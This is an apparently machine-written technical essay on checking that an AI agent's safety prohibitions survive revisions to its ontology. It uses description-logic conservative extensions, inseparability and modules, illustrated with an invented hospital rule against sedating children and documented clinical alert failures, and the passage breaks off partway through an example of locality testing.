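# Checking that safety constraints survive changes to an agent's world model schema

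## How prohibitions are written in a schema, and how schemas change

A schema is an explicit set of concepts, relations and general statements that a computer program uses to describe its world. Computer scientists usually call it an ontology, which Jung, Koopmann and Knorr (2025) define as a formal specification of the concepts in some domain and the relations between them. When a program uses a schema to choose its actions, its safety rules use the schema's concepts too. For instance, a rule against giving sedatives to children depends on which drugs the program classes as sedatives and which patients it classes as children. Schemas change often, and a change to either concept can alter what the rule forbids even if nobody edits the rule. Anyone who relies on the rule therefore needs a way to check that it still forbids what it was meant to forbid.

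A safety rule at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston partly failed in this way. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert that prompted doctors to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, so it kept searching for code 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still fired for them and missed only those who started later. Because those patients would not have triggered the alert until they had taken the drug for a year, the change had no effect in the first year. One of the investigators found the fault by accident in February 2013, when the alert failed during a demonstration. By then the alert had fired 23,519 times,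 while a model of its normal behaviour predicted 33,293.

The same researchers surveyed 29 chief medical information officers at American hospitals. Of these, 27 had seen a decision-support system malfunction, and 18 reported trouble after changes to data codes or fields. The sample was small and not representative, but the problem is clearly not limited to one hospital.

### Agents that act through a schema

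Some recent AI agents depend on a schema far more than that alert did. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes OaK, a system built around a large language model (LLM). Its schema lists entity types and the relations between them, and a set of functions determines which computations the agent can run on data in that form. Once the designers freeze the schema and functions, the agent cannot name a concept or run a computation that these do not declare. The restriction improves performance. On a travel-planning benchmark, with one of the two underlying models tested, 55.9% of OaK's plans met every constraint, compared with 15.3% for a plain agent and 51.5% for the best competing method.

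OaK's schema goes through rounds of revision before it is frozen. In each round, a second model evaluates the agent's performance and proposes adding, deleting or modifying entity types and relations. A logical reasoner, HermiT, then tests the new draft for contradictions and for classes that cannot have any members. HermiT does not compare the draft with the previous one, so it cannot detect when a rule that used to hold no longer does.

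In Sterling's (2026) *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, a human expert writes the schema for a field such as healthcare billing, and a language model uses it to derive the agents' roles and a list of invariants, which are conditions that must always hold. Suppose one invariant caps spending at $100,000, and two agents want to spend $45,000 and $60,000. Each request is within the cap, but together they exceed it. The agents can only propose changes, and a supervising program with access to the whole state commits a change only if every invariant still holds.

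Sterling proves that the invariants hold whatever the agents propose. The proof does not cover whether an invariant expresses the real policy well, and the system enforces a badly expressed one anyway. In Sterling's method, the expert also clarifies the schema after watching the system run. An invariant that expressed the policy well under the old schema may express it badly under the clarified one, and the proof does not detect this.

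### Concepts, roles and entailment

Checking a prohibition requires a language in which its consequences are exact. Description logics are a family of such languages, and they underlie OWL, the standard ontology language of the Web. *A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) describes their basic parts. A concept stands for a set of things, such as all children, and a role stands for a relation between two things, such as a dose and the patient who receives it. The general statements of a schema, such as "Every child is a patient", make up its TBox. Particular facts recorded in the schema's vocabulary, such as "Anna is a child", make up the ABox.

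Four pieces of notation are enough to write a prohibition and most of the changes that can befall it.

| Notation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C ⊑ D | Every C is a D | Child ⊑ Patient |
| C ⊓ D | The things that are both C and D | Child ⊓ Diabetic: diabetic children |
| ∃r.C | The things that stand in relation r to at least one C | ∃to.Child: whatever goes to at least one child |
| ⊥ | The concept with no members | C ⊑ ⊥: there are no Cs |

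A model of a schema is a possible situation in which all the schema's statements are true. More exactly, it consists of a non-empty collection of things, a set of those things for each concept name, and a set of pairs of them for each role name. The statement C ⊑ D is true in a model if the set for C lies inside the set for D. A schema entails a statement if the statement is true in every model of the schema, so a single model of the schema in which the statement is false is enough to show that the schema does not entail it.

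Two features of this definition matter for prohibitions. First, adding statements can rule models out but never bring new ones in, so an addition never cancels an entailment. Second, as Krötzsch and colleagues stress, the intended meaning of a name has no influence on what follows from the statements that contain it. If X17 replaces Sedative throughout a schema, the same deductions follow, apart from the new name. Something outside the logic, such as a barcode reader, an image classifier or the habits of the clerks who enter the data, has to connect the name to the vials in the cupboard. This connection is the concept's grounding.

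### A prohibition in a hospital schema

Imagine an agent that gives medicines in a hospital and may not give sedatives to children. (Real hospitals do sedate children, under supervision; the example is invented and kept simple.) Its schema, T0, has six statements:

```
Midazolam ⊑ Sedative
Sedative ⊑ Drug
Analgesic ⊑ Drug
Antihistamine ⊑ Drug
Child ⊑ Patient
Administer ⊓ ∃drug.Sedative ⊓ ∃to.Child ⊑ Forbidden
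```

The last line is the prohibition. It means that any act of administering a sedative to a child is forbidden. *Administer* is the class of acts of giving a medicine, the role *drug* connects such an act to the medicine, and the role *to* connects it to the patient. Jung and colleagues give a statement with the same logical form, by which any car that has an electric motor as a part is an electric car. Their statement classifies an object, while the hospital's classifies an action.

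Suppose the agent plans to give Anna, a child, the contents of a vial of midazolam. Before acting, it enters the plan in the ABox as five facts: Administer(dose1), drug(dose1, vial7), Midazolam(vial7), to(dose1, anna) and Child(anna). A reasoner can then proceed as follows.

1. Vial7 is midazolam and all midazolam is a sedative, so vial7 is a sedative.
2. Dose1 involves vial7, so dose1 belongs to ∃drug.Sedative.
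3. Dose1 goes to Anna, who is a child, so dose1 belongs to ∃to.Child.
4. Dose1 is also an act of administering. It meets all three conditions of the prohibition, and Forbidden(dose1) follows.

This reasoning does not depend on Anna or the vial in particular. T0 entails the general statement Administer ⊓ ∃drug.Midazolam ⊓ ∃to.Child ⊑ Forbidden, although no line of T0 mentions both midazolam and Forbidden. But T0 does not forbid giving antihistamines to children, because all six of its statements are true in a situation that contains one child, one antihistamine that is not a sedative, and one act of giving the antihistamine to the child, and in which the class Forbidden is empty.

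Writing the prohibition for the whole class of sedatives makes it easy to extend. When the pharmacy buys a new sedative, one line that places it under Sedative is enough to apply the prohibition to it. People who write medical rules rely on this. *SNOMED CT Concept Hierarchies for Computable Clinical Phenotypes*, a study of rules built on a large clinical terminology, notes that a rule that refers to the hierarchy generally picks up new descendants of a class automatically.

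The drawback is that the prohibition now depends on lines far away from it, which other people maintain for other purposes. Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, adapts a real case report into a scenario where this goes wrong. A drug database puts medicines with both alpha-blocking and beta-blocking effects in a separate class, not under beta-blockers. A software engineer assumes the opposite and writes a rule that recommends a beta-blocker after a heart attack to anyone not already taking one. A patient on one of the dual-effect drugs gets a second beta-blocker and dies of an overdose. The rule would have been sound if the database had included a line of the form C ⊑ D, stating that the dual-effect drugs are beta-blockers.

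### Two rules of action

Entailment does not stop an action by itself. Krötzsch and colleagues warn against confusing description logic statements with database constraints. If a database has the constraint that all sons are male, a son with no recorded sex causes an error, whereas it follows in a description logic that the son is male. T0 likewise only puts dose1 in the class Forbidden, and a control program outside the schema has to refuse to carry it out. That program needs a rule, which can be to act unless the schema and the records prove the action forbidden, or to act only if they prove it permitted.

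The two rules give different results when information is missing. Description logics make the open-world assumption, which means they leave open whatever their statements do not settle. Suppose the records list Ben as a patient but do not give his age. He is a child in some models and not in others, so it does not follow that a dose of midazolam for him is forbidden, nor that it is allowed. An agent following the first rule would give the dose, while an agent following the second would not.

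An agent that followed the second rule with T0 alone would never do anything. Forbidden occurs only on the right-hand side of T0's statements, so any model of T0 is still a model after Forbidden is enlarged to cover everything. T0 therefore never proves that an action is not forbidden. A hospital that preferred the second rule would also have to write permissions, such as one for giving analgesics to adults.

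The hospital agent follows the first rule. If a revision removes a proof that an action is forbidden, the agent becomes free to perform it. If a revision adds such a proof, the agent refuses more actions, which can also harm a patient who needs the drug. Under the second rule, the dangerous revisions would be those that add proofs of permission.

It is easy to misjudge whether a failing rule will fire too often or too rarely. Another alert that Wright and colleagues investigated recommended antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, to patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking any. After a server restart, the service that classified drugs began returning empty antiplatelet classes. Because the alert depended on the absence of such a drug, it did not go silent, as one might expect, but fired for every coronary patient, 94,343 times in 19 days against an expected 24,751.

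### Six revisions of the hospital schema

Schemas in use are often large and keep changing. SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology, has more than 300,000 concept names (Botoeva, Konev and colleagues, 2016, *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*). The Gene Ontology, which biologists use to interpret experiments, is over twenty years old, and its rate of change is still rising (Hegde, Vendetti and colleagues, 2024, *A Change Language for Ontologies and Knowledge Graphs*). Members of an international research network reported in *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation* that changes to the SNOMED CT hierarchy altered the sets of concepts they had built on it.

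Hegde and colleagues sort the edits into creating a concept, retiring one, merging two, and adding or deleting links between concepts. Moving a concept means deleting one parent link and adding another. Curators in their survey named the comparison tools ROBOT and Bubastis, which list the statements that differ between two versions. A prohibition does not appear in that list if its own line has not changed.

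The six revisions below cover most of these kinds. Each starts afresh from T0, and each has a plausible, if invented, motive.

| Revision | Change | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Add Teenager ≡ Child ⊓ Aged13To17 | A clinic for adolescents wants its own patient list |
| R2 | Delete Midazolam ⊑ Sedative | A curator starts to move midazolam elsewhere and does not finish |
| R3 | Add Antihistamine ⊑ Sedative | Some antihistamines make patients drowsy |
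| R4 | Add Infant ⊑ Patient and Minor ⊑ Patient; new records use these in place of Child | The admissions desk wants finer age groups |
| R5 | Merge Sedative and Analgesic into CentrallyActingDrug | The pharmacy wants one class for drugs that act on the brain and spinal cord |
| R6 | Add the action type PaediatricAdminister; add Administer ⊓ ∃to.Child ⊑ ⊥ | Doses for children get a procedure of their own |

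In R1, the sign ≡ means that two concepts have exactly the same members. Teenager and the age band Aged13To17 are both new names, and R1 defines a teenager as a child in that band. Botoeva and colleagues call the addition of a defined name a definitorial extension.

R2 and R3 each affect one link in the hierarchy. According to *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*, errors in links do the most damage to reasoning, because a wrong or missing link misplaces concepts and disrupts the decision-support rules that depend on the hierarchy.

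R4 takes place partly outside the schema. The TBox gains two concepts, Infant and Minor, and keeps everything it had, including Child and the prohibition, but no axiom connects the new concepts to Child. Old records still use Child, but the admissions desk now enters a different word for a new six-year-old patient.

*Rule-based Generation of Diff Evolution Mappings between Ontology Versions* (2010) breaks a merge into mappings, one from each old concept to the new one, and defines a split as the inverse operation. In R5, Sedative and Analgesic both map to CentrallyActingDrug, which replaces them under Drug, and midazolam now falls under the merged class. The mappings do not specify what should happen to the prohibition, which still contains the word Sedative.

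R6 puts giving medicine to a child under a new act type, separate from Administer, and adds a declaration that no Administer act has a child recipient. Existing records of Administer acts with child recipients have to move to the new type, because they would otherwise contradict the declaration.

### Four views of what survival requires

None of the six revised schemas contains a contradiction, and every named concept in them can still have members. A test that checks only these two properties, like the core of the test HermiT runs for OaK, would pass all six. There are four views on what a better test should require.

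The first view is that the revised schema must have exactly the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the original had. Logicians call an enlarged schema that meets this condition a conservative extension. The second is that engineers must identify the statements on which a prohibition depends and allow no edit to affect them. The third is that someone must translate the prohibition into the new concepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) makes the related point that goals an agent has defined in its old concepts may not be well defined in its new ones. The fourth is that the old wording often does not settle whether a prohibition covers a new kind of case, so people have to decide.

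## First view: the old vocabulary must keep exactly the same consequences

*Did I Damage my Ontology?* (Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter, 2006) considers a developer who extends a well-tested schema to cover a new part of the domain. The developer can add anything about new concepts. But if the additions have new consequences for the old concepts, programs that already use the schema may behave in ways that nobody tested. These consequences can be hard to foresee, since they may follow only from several statements together. The first view therefore counts a revision as harmless only if the old vocabulary keeps exactly the same consequences.

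This standard suits prohibitions because nobody has to list them first. Most of the prohibitions that a large schema entails do not appear in any of its lines, as with T0's prohibition on giving midazolam to children. If every consequence in the old vocabulary stays the same, so do these prohibitions.

### Conservative extensions

Let T be the old schema and T′ an extension of it, so T′ contains all of T's statements and possibly more. T′ is a conservative extension of T if every statement C ⊑ D that uses only names from T and is entailed by T′ is also entailed by T. T′ can still be conservative if it entails new statements that involve a new name.

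An equivalent definition uses satisfiable concepts. A concept is satisfiable relative to a schema if it has a member in at least one model of the schema. T′ is a conservative extension of T if every concept in T's vocabulary that is satisfiable relative to T is still satisfiable relative to T′.

The two definitions agree because C ⊑ D is true exactly when C ⊓ ¬D has no members, where ¬D stands for the things that are not D. So if T′ entails C ⊑ D and T does not, then C ⊓ ¬D was satisfiable before the extension and no longer is. Conversely, if some concept C stops being satisfiable, then C ⊑ ⊥ is a new consequence. Such a concept is called a witness. It proves that the extension is not conservative, and the developer can examine it to find out what changed.

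Ghilardi and colleagues add a version for developers who want to protect only part of a schema, such as a core that many other schemas share. The developer chooses a protected vocabulary, Σ, from the names in T, and the definition applies only to statements and concepts built from names in Σ. New consequences outside Σ are acceptable and may even be the purpose of the revision.

Their example begins with a schema of one statement, in which ⊤ stands for the concept that contains everything:

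```
WebService ⊑ ∃provider.⊤ ⊓ ∃input.⊤ ⊓ ∃output.⊤
```

Every web service has at least one provider, one input and one output. The developer then describes a special class of services that take an integer and an array:

```
MyWebService ⊑ WebService ⊓ ∃input.Integer ⊓ ∃input.Array
Integer ⊓ Array ⊑ ⊥
```

This extension is conservative because any model of the original schema becomes a model of the larger one if the four old names keep their interpretations and the three new concepts have no members. Every concept in the old vocabulary that could have members therefore still can. An application that uses only the four old names can safely switch to the larger schema.

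Next, the developer adds that these services also take a user ID, which is neither an integer nor an array:

```
MyWebService ⊑ ∃input.UserID
UserID ⊓ Array ⊑ ⊥
UserID ⊓ Integer ⊑ ⊥
```

MyWebService is now one of the old names, and this second extension is not conservative. A witness is MyWebService ⊓ ∀input.(Integer ⊔ Array), where ⊔ means "or" and ∀input.C means the things whose inputs are all Cs. Before the second extension, a service with one integer and one array as its only inputs belonged to this concept. Now every MyWebService also has a user ID as an input, so the concept is empty. The developer may well have intended this, but the witness shows that any application that assumed the inputs were all integers or arrays needs to be rechecked.

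Developers can already run partial checks of this kind. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) describes an extension of a buildings vocabulary with 14 classes and 17 properties for planning retrofits. A program looked for new consequences over the base vocabulary and found none, and the whole planning step took less than a second. The program uses rules that only approximate OWL. Any new consequence it finds is real, but it can miss some, so finding none does not prove that the extension is conservative.

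Other tools do not compare consequences. In *OntoExtend* (2026), a language model proposes extensions, and a validator checks that they are well-formed and that new properties follow the project's modelling conventions. The line that R3 adds to the hospital schema, Antihistamine ⊑ Sedative, is well-formed and introduces no property, so it could pass these checks.

### Lost and gained consequences

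The definition of a conservative extension covers only additions, and R2 deletes a line. Botoeva and colleagues therefore use a more general notion, inseparability, which applies to any two schemas. For a protected vocabulary Σ, the differences between an old schema T and a new schema T′ fall into two sets:

```
Lost:    statements over Σ that T entails and T′ does not
Gained:  statements over Σ that T′ entails and T does not
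```

The schemas are inseparable over Σ if both sets are empty. A conservative extension is the special case in which T′ contains T and Σ consists of all the names in T. Jung and colleagues write the difference between two schemas with the arguments in the opposite order from Botoeva and colleagues, so the same formula can mean the losses in one text and the gains in the other.

If two schemas differ in any consequence, they differ in infinitely many, because each new consequence implies others, so a tool has to summarise the differences. Konev, Ludwig and colleagues do this in *The Logical Difference for the Lightweight Description Logic EL* (2014) for a class of simple schemas in which every difference directly involves at least one concept name. Their program, CEX2, lists these names, and they have used it to compare versions of SNOMED CT and of the US National Cancer Institute's ontology.

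Simpler comparisons can miss even the deletion of the prohibition itself from T0. The schema would still be free of contradictions, and the hierarchy of named concepts would be the same. Midazolam would still be a sedative, sedatives would still be drugs and children would still be patients, so a comparison of hierarchies would show no change. It would detect R2 and R3, which alter links between named concepts, but not R6, whose declaration concerns a combination of concepts.

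Some ontology engineers object that a purely logical comparison leaves out too much. Two versions can have the same models but contain incompatible comments, or one may use constructions that a particular reasoner cannot process. Konev and colleagues accept this and regard logical comparison as a complement to comparing the text. A list of edited lines helps a curator undo a mistake, although it does not show which prohibitions changed.

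### From general statements to particular acts

So far the comparison concerns general statements, but the hospital agent asks whether a particular act, such as dose1, is forbidden given the records. Botoeva and colleagues distinguish three versions of inseparability, and the choice between them matters for such questions.

The concept version, used above, requires the two schemas to entail the same statements C ⊑ D over Σ. The query version requires them to give the same answers to the same queries, whatever facts over Σ the ABox contains. The model version requires that any model of either schema can be turned into a model of the other by changing only what the names outside Σ stand for.

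The agent needs the query version, with a single question. Write (T, A) ⊨ Forbidden(a) if the schema T together with the facts A entails that a is forbidden. The condition is then:

```
For every set of facts A over Σ, and every a that A mentions:
(T, A) ⊨ Forbidden(a)   if and only if   (T′, A) ⊨ Forbidden(a)
```

The condition requires both schemas to forbid the same actions, whatever the records contain. It has to cover every possible set of facts because the hospital's records change every hour, and agreement on today's patients would not prove that the schemas will agree on tomorrow's.

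Lutz, Walther and Wolter (2007), in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics*, point out that the concept version does not guarantee the same answers to queries. Botoeva and colleagues give an abstract example, which is easy to adapt to the hospital. Suppose the records also state who gives each dose, through a role called *by*, and that the hospital adds a concept Staff with two new prohibitions:

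```
Administer ⊓ ∃by.Staff ⊓ ∃to.Staff ⊑ Forbidden
Administer ⊓ ∃by.¬Staff ⊓ ∃to.¬Staff ⊑ Forbidden
```

Staff may not treat staff, and visitors may not treat patients or visitors. Carla plans to give herself an antihistamine, and the records do not say whether she works at the hospital. The first rule forbids this if she does, and the second forbids it if she does not. It is therefore forbidden in either case, which did not follow from the old schema.

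Yet if Σ contains the old names and *by* but not Staff, the concept version finds no difference, at least when it uses ALC, the basic description logic with ⊓, ⊔, ¬, ∃ and ∀. No ALC concept can express that the giver and the recipient are the same person. Any situation that satisfies an ALC concept has a counterpart, indistinguishable in ALC, in which a separate person fills each role in each act. We can make all the givers in the counterpart staff and all the recipients non-staff, and then neither new prohibition applies. So every concept over Σ that was satisfiable still is, although the agent now refuses an act it would have performed before.

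T0 is too simple for this problem to arise. Its statements use only concept names, ⊓ and ∃, which belong to a small description logic called EL. For schemas in EL, Botoeva and colleagues report that the concept version and the query version agree, provided the queries are about particular things and whatever is connected to them. "Is this dose forbidden?" is such a query. The two prohibitions about staff are not in EL because they use negation.

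The model version is stricter than the other two, so any revision that passes it also passes them. It detects the prohibitions about staff. The old schema has a model in which Carla treats herself and the act is not forbidden, and no choice of who counts as staff turns this into a model of the new schema. No algorithm can decide the model version in general, even for ALC, but a proof by hand is often short for a small revision.

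### Verdicts on four revisions

Let Σ contain every name in T0. The table gives the most important difference that each revision makes over Σ.

| Revision | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| R1: define Teenager | Nothing | Nothing |
| R2: delete Midazolam ⊑ Sedative | Administer ⊓ ∃drug.Midazolam ⊓ ∃to.Child ⊑ Forbidden | Nothing |
| R3: add Antihistamine ⊑ Sedative | Nothing | Administer ⊓ ∃drug.Antihistamine ⊓ ∃to.Child ⊑ Forbidden |
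| R6: add PaediatricAdminister and the declaration about Administer | Nothing | Administer ⊓ ∃to.Child ⊑ ⊥ |

R1 passes all three versions. Any model of T0 can be extended to a model of the revised schema by letting Aged13To17 stand for any set of things and Teenager for the children in that set. The old names keep the same members. The revised schema entails that giving midazolam to a teenager is forbidden, but teenagers are children, so T0 already forbade every such act.

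R2 fails because it loses consequences. All five remaining statements of the schema can be true in a situation that contains Anna, dose1 and vial7, where the vial is midazolam but not a sedative and nothing is forbidden. The five facts about dose1 therefore no longer entail Forbidden(dose1), so the agent gives Anna the midazolam. These facts use only names in Σ, so they are a witness for the query version. R2 also loses Midazolam ⊑ Drug, which followed from the deleted line. It adds no consequences, because every remaining statement was in T0.

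R3 widens the prohibition without adding new names. Such an extension is conservative only if the old schema already entailed every added statement, and T0 did not entail that antihistamines are sedatives. A witness is the concept Administer ⊓ ∃drug.Antihistamine ⊓ ∃to.Child ⊓ ¬Forbidden, which describes giving a child an antihistamine when this is not forbidden. It could have members under T0 but cannot under R3, so the agent now refuses to treat a child's hay fever. The curator added R3 because some antihistamines make patients drowsy, but that supports a narrower statement than the one added.

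Any informative statement that connects two old concepts fails this test. A schema to which nobody could add such statements would soon be useless, so rejecting every revision that fails would arguably be far too strict. Ghilardi and colleagues leave the decision to the developer, who may find on inspecting the witness that the change was intended. For R3, the hospital would have to ask a clinician.

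The condition on forbidden acts is also less strict than full inseparability. Suppose a pharmacist adds Antihistamine ⊑ Analgesic to T0. This creates a new, false consequence in the old vocabulary, but the two schemas still forbid the same acts because no prohibition in T0 concerns analgesics. However, the weaker test has to be repeated when the hospital adds a prohibition on analgesics.

Shrinking Σ is a riskier way to get fewer alarms. If the hospital leaves Antihistamine out of Σ, R3 passes even the model version, because any model of T0 becomes a model of the revised schema once Antihistamine has no members. But the agent still refuses to give antihistamines to children. Σ therefore needs to include every name that can occur in the agent's records, not only those in the prohibition.

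R6 makes the prohibition vacuous. The revised schema still entails that giving a child a sedative through an Administer act is forbidden, but there can be no such acts. The witness is Administer ⊓ ∃to.Child, which could have members under T0 but not under the revised schema. The agent instead records its plan to sedate Anna as a PaediatricAdminister act, which no statement forbids.

The check detects this harm only indirectly. PaediatricAdminister is a new name, so the unsafe dose lies outside Σ. The change fails the test only because it also declares that no Administer act has a child as its recipient. If the hospital had introduced the new type of act without that declaration, the two schemas would have been inseparable over Σ, as they are under R4, and the agent would have been just as free to sedate Anna.

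In the query version, the verdict on R6 also depends on how the check treats contradictory records. Suppose the hospital forgets to convert one old record of an Administer act with a child recipient. That record contradicts the declaration, and everything follows from a contradiction, so a reasoner can derive that every act in the records is forbidden. Botoeva and colleagues' definition counts this as a difference between the schemas. They also mention a variant that considers only facts consistent with both schemas. R6 would pass under that variant, because the declaration only rules situations out and gives no new way to prove that an act is forbidden. When the facts are consistent with the declaration, the old and new schemas therefore forbid the same acts. A hospital that wants to detect emptied prohibitions should keep contradictory facts in the comparison.

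### Why additions lose nothing

The only revision in the table with a loss is also the only deletion, because an addition never cancels an entailment. So if the old schema and a given set of facts forbid an act, the extended schema and the same facts forbid it too.

Logics with this property are called monotonic. Jung and colleagues contrast them with logic programming, where an addition can invalidate earlier conclusions. So in a description logic, a conservativity check on an addition protects against widened and emptied prohibitions and does not need to protect against lost ones. Finding losses after a deletion, a merge or a rewritten definition requires comparing the schemas in the other direction as well.

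This makes additions fairly safe for an agent that acts unless an act is forbidden, as long as the records stay the same. The protection doesn't cover R6, because R6 changes how the agent records its plans.

Now suppose that the agent acts only if it can prove an act permitted, and that the hospital has added this permission to T0:

```
Administer ⊓ ∃drug.Analgesic ⊓ ∃to.Child ⊑ Permitted
```

A curator then adds Midazolam ⊑ Analgesic by mistake. The facts about dose1 now entail Permitted(dose1), so the agent gives Anna the midazolam. They still entail Forbidden(dose1), but this agent checks only for permissions. Under the other rule, the mistake would have been harmless, because the agent would have found the proof that the dose is forbidden and refused.

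For an agent that needs permission, then, additions are the dangerous revisions, and deletions can only make it refuse more. The condition to check is the same as before, with Permitted in place of Forbidden. Contradictions are also worse for this agent. After R6, a single unconverted record would entail that every act is permitted as well as forbidden, so the control program has to test the records for contradictions before it relies on any proof.

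### The language of comparison

Whether an extension counts as conservative also depends on which statements the comparison can express. Lutz and colleagues illustrate this with a schema for a university. It states that every lecture has at least one subject and that an introductory lecture on theoretical computer science, Intro_TCS, is a lecture. The developer adds three statements:

```
Intro_TCS ⊑ ∃has_subject.AutomataTheory
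Intro_TCS ⊑ ∃has_subject.ComplexityTheory
AutomataTheory ⊓ ComplexityTheory ⊑ ⊥
```

Each introductory lecture now covers two different subjects. Let Σ contain the old names for lectures and their subjects, but not the two new names. In a language with number restrictions, the concept Intro_TCS ⊓ (≤ 1 has_subject) describes introductory lectures with at most one subject. This concept could have members before the extension but cannot now, so the extension is not conservative.

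ALC cannot count a lecture's subjects. It can express that a lecture has a subject of a given kind, or that all its subjects are of a given kind, but a lecture with one subject satisfies exactly the same ALC concepts as a lecture with two identical copies of that subject. Without the names AutomataTheory and ComplexityTheory, ALC cannot distinguish the copies. The same extension is therefore conservative if the comparison uses ALC. It is also conservative if the comparison uses ALCI, as Lutz and colleagues do. ALCI is somewhat richer than ALC because it can also follow roles backwards.

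Two schemas can match when compared in ALC and still differ once the same prohibition is later added to both. Suppose the hospital schema states that every CombinationDose is an Administer act that involves some drug. A revision adds that each one contains an opioid and an antiemetic, which are never the same drug. If Opioid and Antiemetic are outside Σ, a comparison in ALC shows no difference. The ward then adds a prohibition on giving a child two drugs in one act. The revised schema now implies that a combination dose for a child is forbidden, but the old one does not, since the dose might contain only one drug.

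Counting is not the only thing that a comparison can miss. Botoeva and colleagues give an abstract example that also has a hospital version. Suppose Σ contains the names in T0 and the concept Registered, and a revision adds two statements with the new names *guardian* and Visitor:

```
Child ⊑ ∃guardian.Visitor
Visitor ⊓ Registered ⊑ ⊥
```

In the new schema, every child has a guardian who is a visitor, and no visitor is registered. The old and new schemas still agree over Σ in both the concept version and the query version, because only a role outside Σ connects the visitors to the children. Suppose someone later adds ⊤ ⊑ Registered so that the schema describes only registered people and things. This is harmless with the old schema, but with the new one there can be no visitors and therefore no children, so the prohibition on sedating children no longer rules anything out.

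The model version would have revealed the difference before anyone added the line, because it does not depend on a choice of language. Botoeva and colleagues report that the concept version can be fixed by adding to ALC a universal role, which links everything to everything. The comparison can then express that if any child exists, something is unregistered, which is a new consequence over Σ. They also report that, in this richer language, schemas that agree over Σ still agree after the same statements are added to both, provided the added statements share only names in Σ with the schemas.

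But a more expressive language is not always better. Ghilardi and colleagues suggest that a developer may want an extension to be conservative for ordinary concepts but not for those with number restrictions, for example when the extension is meant to specify how many inputs a service has. If a hospital might later write prohibitions with number restrictions, the comparison needs to include such restrictions from the start, or somebody has to repeat the comparison whenever the hospital adds such a prohibition.

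## Second view: revisions must be kept away from the prohibitions

Under the second view, engineers limit what a revision may change. They find the statements a prohibition depends on, lock them, and then accept new statements only in forms that cannot interfere with the locked ones. Under the first view, a hospital would instead compare the revised schema with the old one after every change.

In *Modular Reuse of Ontologies*, Cuenca Grau, Horrocks and colleagues (2008) worked out the logic of this approach for a related problem. An engineer writing a schema about research projects borrows the terms CysticFibrosis and GeneticDisorder from a medical schema. The engineer is not a doctor, so nothing in the projects schema should change what the medical schema implies about those terms. The curators of a hospital's drug list are in much the same position with its prohibitions.

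### Modules

A module is a part of a schema that can stand in for the whole as far as a chosen vocabulary Σ is concerned. More exactly, take a schema T and any other schema that shares only names in Σ with it. A set of T's statements is a module for Σ if adding the set to the other schema always has the same consequences, in that schema's own vocabulary, as adding all of T. The medical schema in Cuenca Grau and colleagues' example contains the following statements, and one more about a gene:

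```
M1   CysticFibrosis ≡ Fibrosis ⊓ ∃locatedIn.Pancreas ⊓ ∃hasOrigin.GeneticOrigin
M2   GeneticFibrosis ≡ Fibrosis ⊓ ∃hasOrigin.GeneticOrigin
M3   Fibrosis ⊓ ∃locatedIn.Pancreas ⊑ GeneticFibrosis
M4   GeneticFibrosis ⊑ GeneticDisorder
```

Together they entail that cystic fibrosis is a genetic disorder. M1, M2 and M4 are enough to prove this, and so are M1, M3 and M4. Each of these sets is a module for the two disease names, and neither contains a smaller one.

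Deleting a statement outside a module never removes a consequence over Σ, because the module entails every such consequence. But a module this small is a poor record of why a consequence holds. If engineers had locked M1, M2 and M4 and later wanted to withdraw the consequence, they might delete M2 and find that the consequence still followed from M3.

A better module for this purpose is self-contained, meaning it can stand in for the schema over all the names that occur in it, not only over Σ. M1, M2 and M4 are not self-contained, because M3 uses only names that occur in them but does not follow from them. The module should also be depleting. *Ontology Module Extraction via Datalog Reasoning* (Armas Romero, Kaminski and colleagues, 2014) uses this word for a module whose removal leaves statements that, taken by themselves, are inseparable from an empty schema over Σ. The modules that engineers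 usually extract meet this condition for all the names in the module as well. They therefore contain every minimal set of statements that proves a consequence over Σ. In the medical example, such a module consists of M1 to M4.

### Safe additions

Locking a module does not protect it from additions. In Cuenca Grau and colleagues' example, the engineer wants to add that projects are different things from diseases, and that every project with a focus on cystic fibrosis also has a focus on a genetic disorder. By mistake, the engineer writes this:

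```
Project ⊓ GeneticDisorder ⊓ CysticFibrosis ⊑ ⊥
∀hasFocus.CysticFibrosis ⊑ ∃hasFocus.GeneticDisorder
```

The trouble is that ∀hasFocus.CysticFibrosis also covers things that have no focus at all.

1. Anything without a focus would have to have a focus on a genetic disorder, which is impossible. So everything has a focus.
2. The projects schema states elsewhere that only projects have a focus. So everything is a project.
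3. No project is both a genetic disorder and a case of cystic fibrosis. So nothing is both.
4. According to the medical schema, all cystic fibrosis is a genetic disorder. So there is no cystic fibrosis.

Two statements meant to describe projects have emptied the concept of a disease, and any prohibition about that disease would now be vacuous.

To exclude such accidents, Cuenca Grau and colleagues define safety for a vocabulary Σ. A set of statements is safe for Σ if adding it to any schema gives a conservative extension of that schema, provided the two share no names outside Σ. The test in the first view covers only one version of one schema. A safe addition is harmless whatever the protected schema contains, so it stays harmless when the medical experts revise their schema or the engineer switches to a different one.

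### A quick test

No algorithm can decide safety exactly for the logic behind OWL DL, the version of OWL that Cuenca Grau and colleagues studied, so they use a sufficient condition called locality. Imagine that the concepts and roles outside Σ are all empty. If a statement is then true whatever the names in Σ stand for, it cannot constrain them, and it is safe. Syntactic locality is a version of this test that needs no reasoner, because it looks only at the form of the statement. For statements as simple as those in the hospital schema, it comes down to a few rules:

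- A concept name or role outside Σ counts as empty.
- C ⊓ D counts as empty if C or D does.
- ∃r.C counts as empty if r or C does.
- C ⊑ D passes if C counts as empty.

Let Σ contain all the names in T0, and suppose the hospital wants a second nurse to check every dose that goes through a pump:

```
Administer ⊓ ∃via.Pump ⊑ NeedsSecondCheck
```

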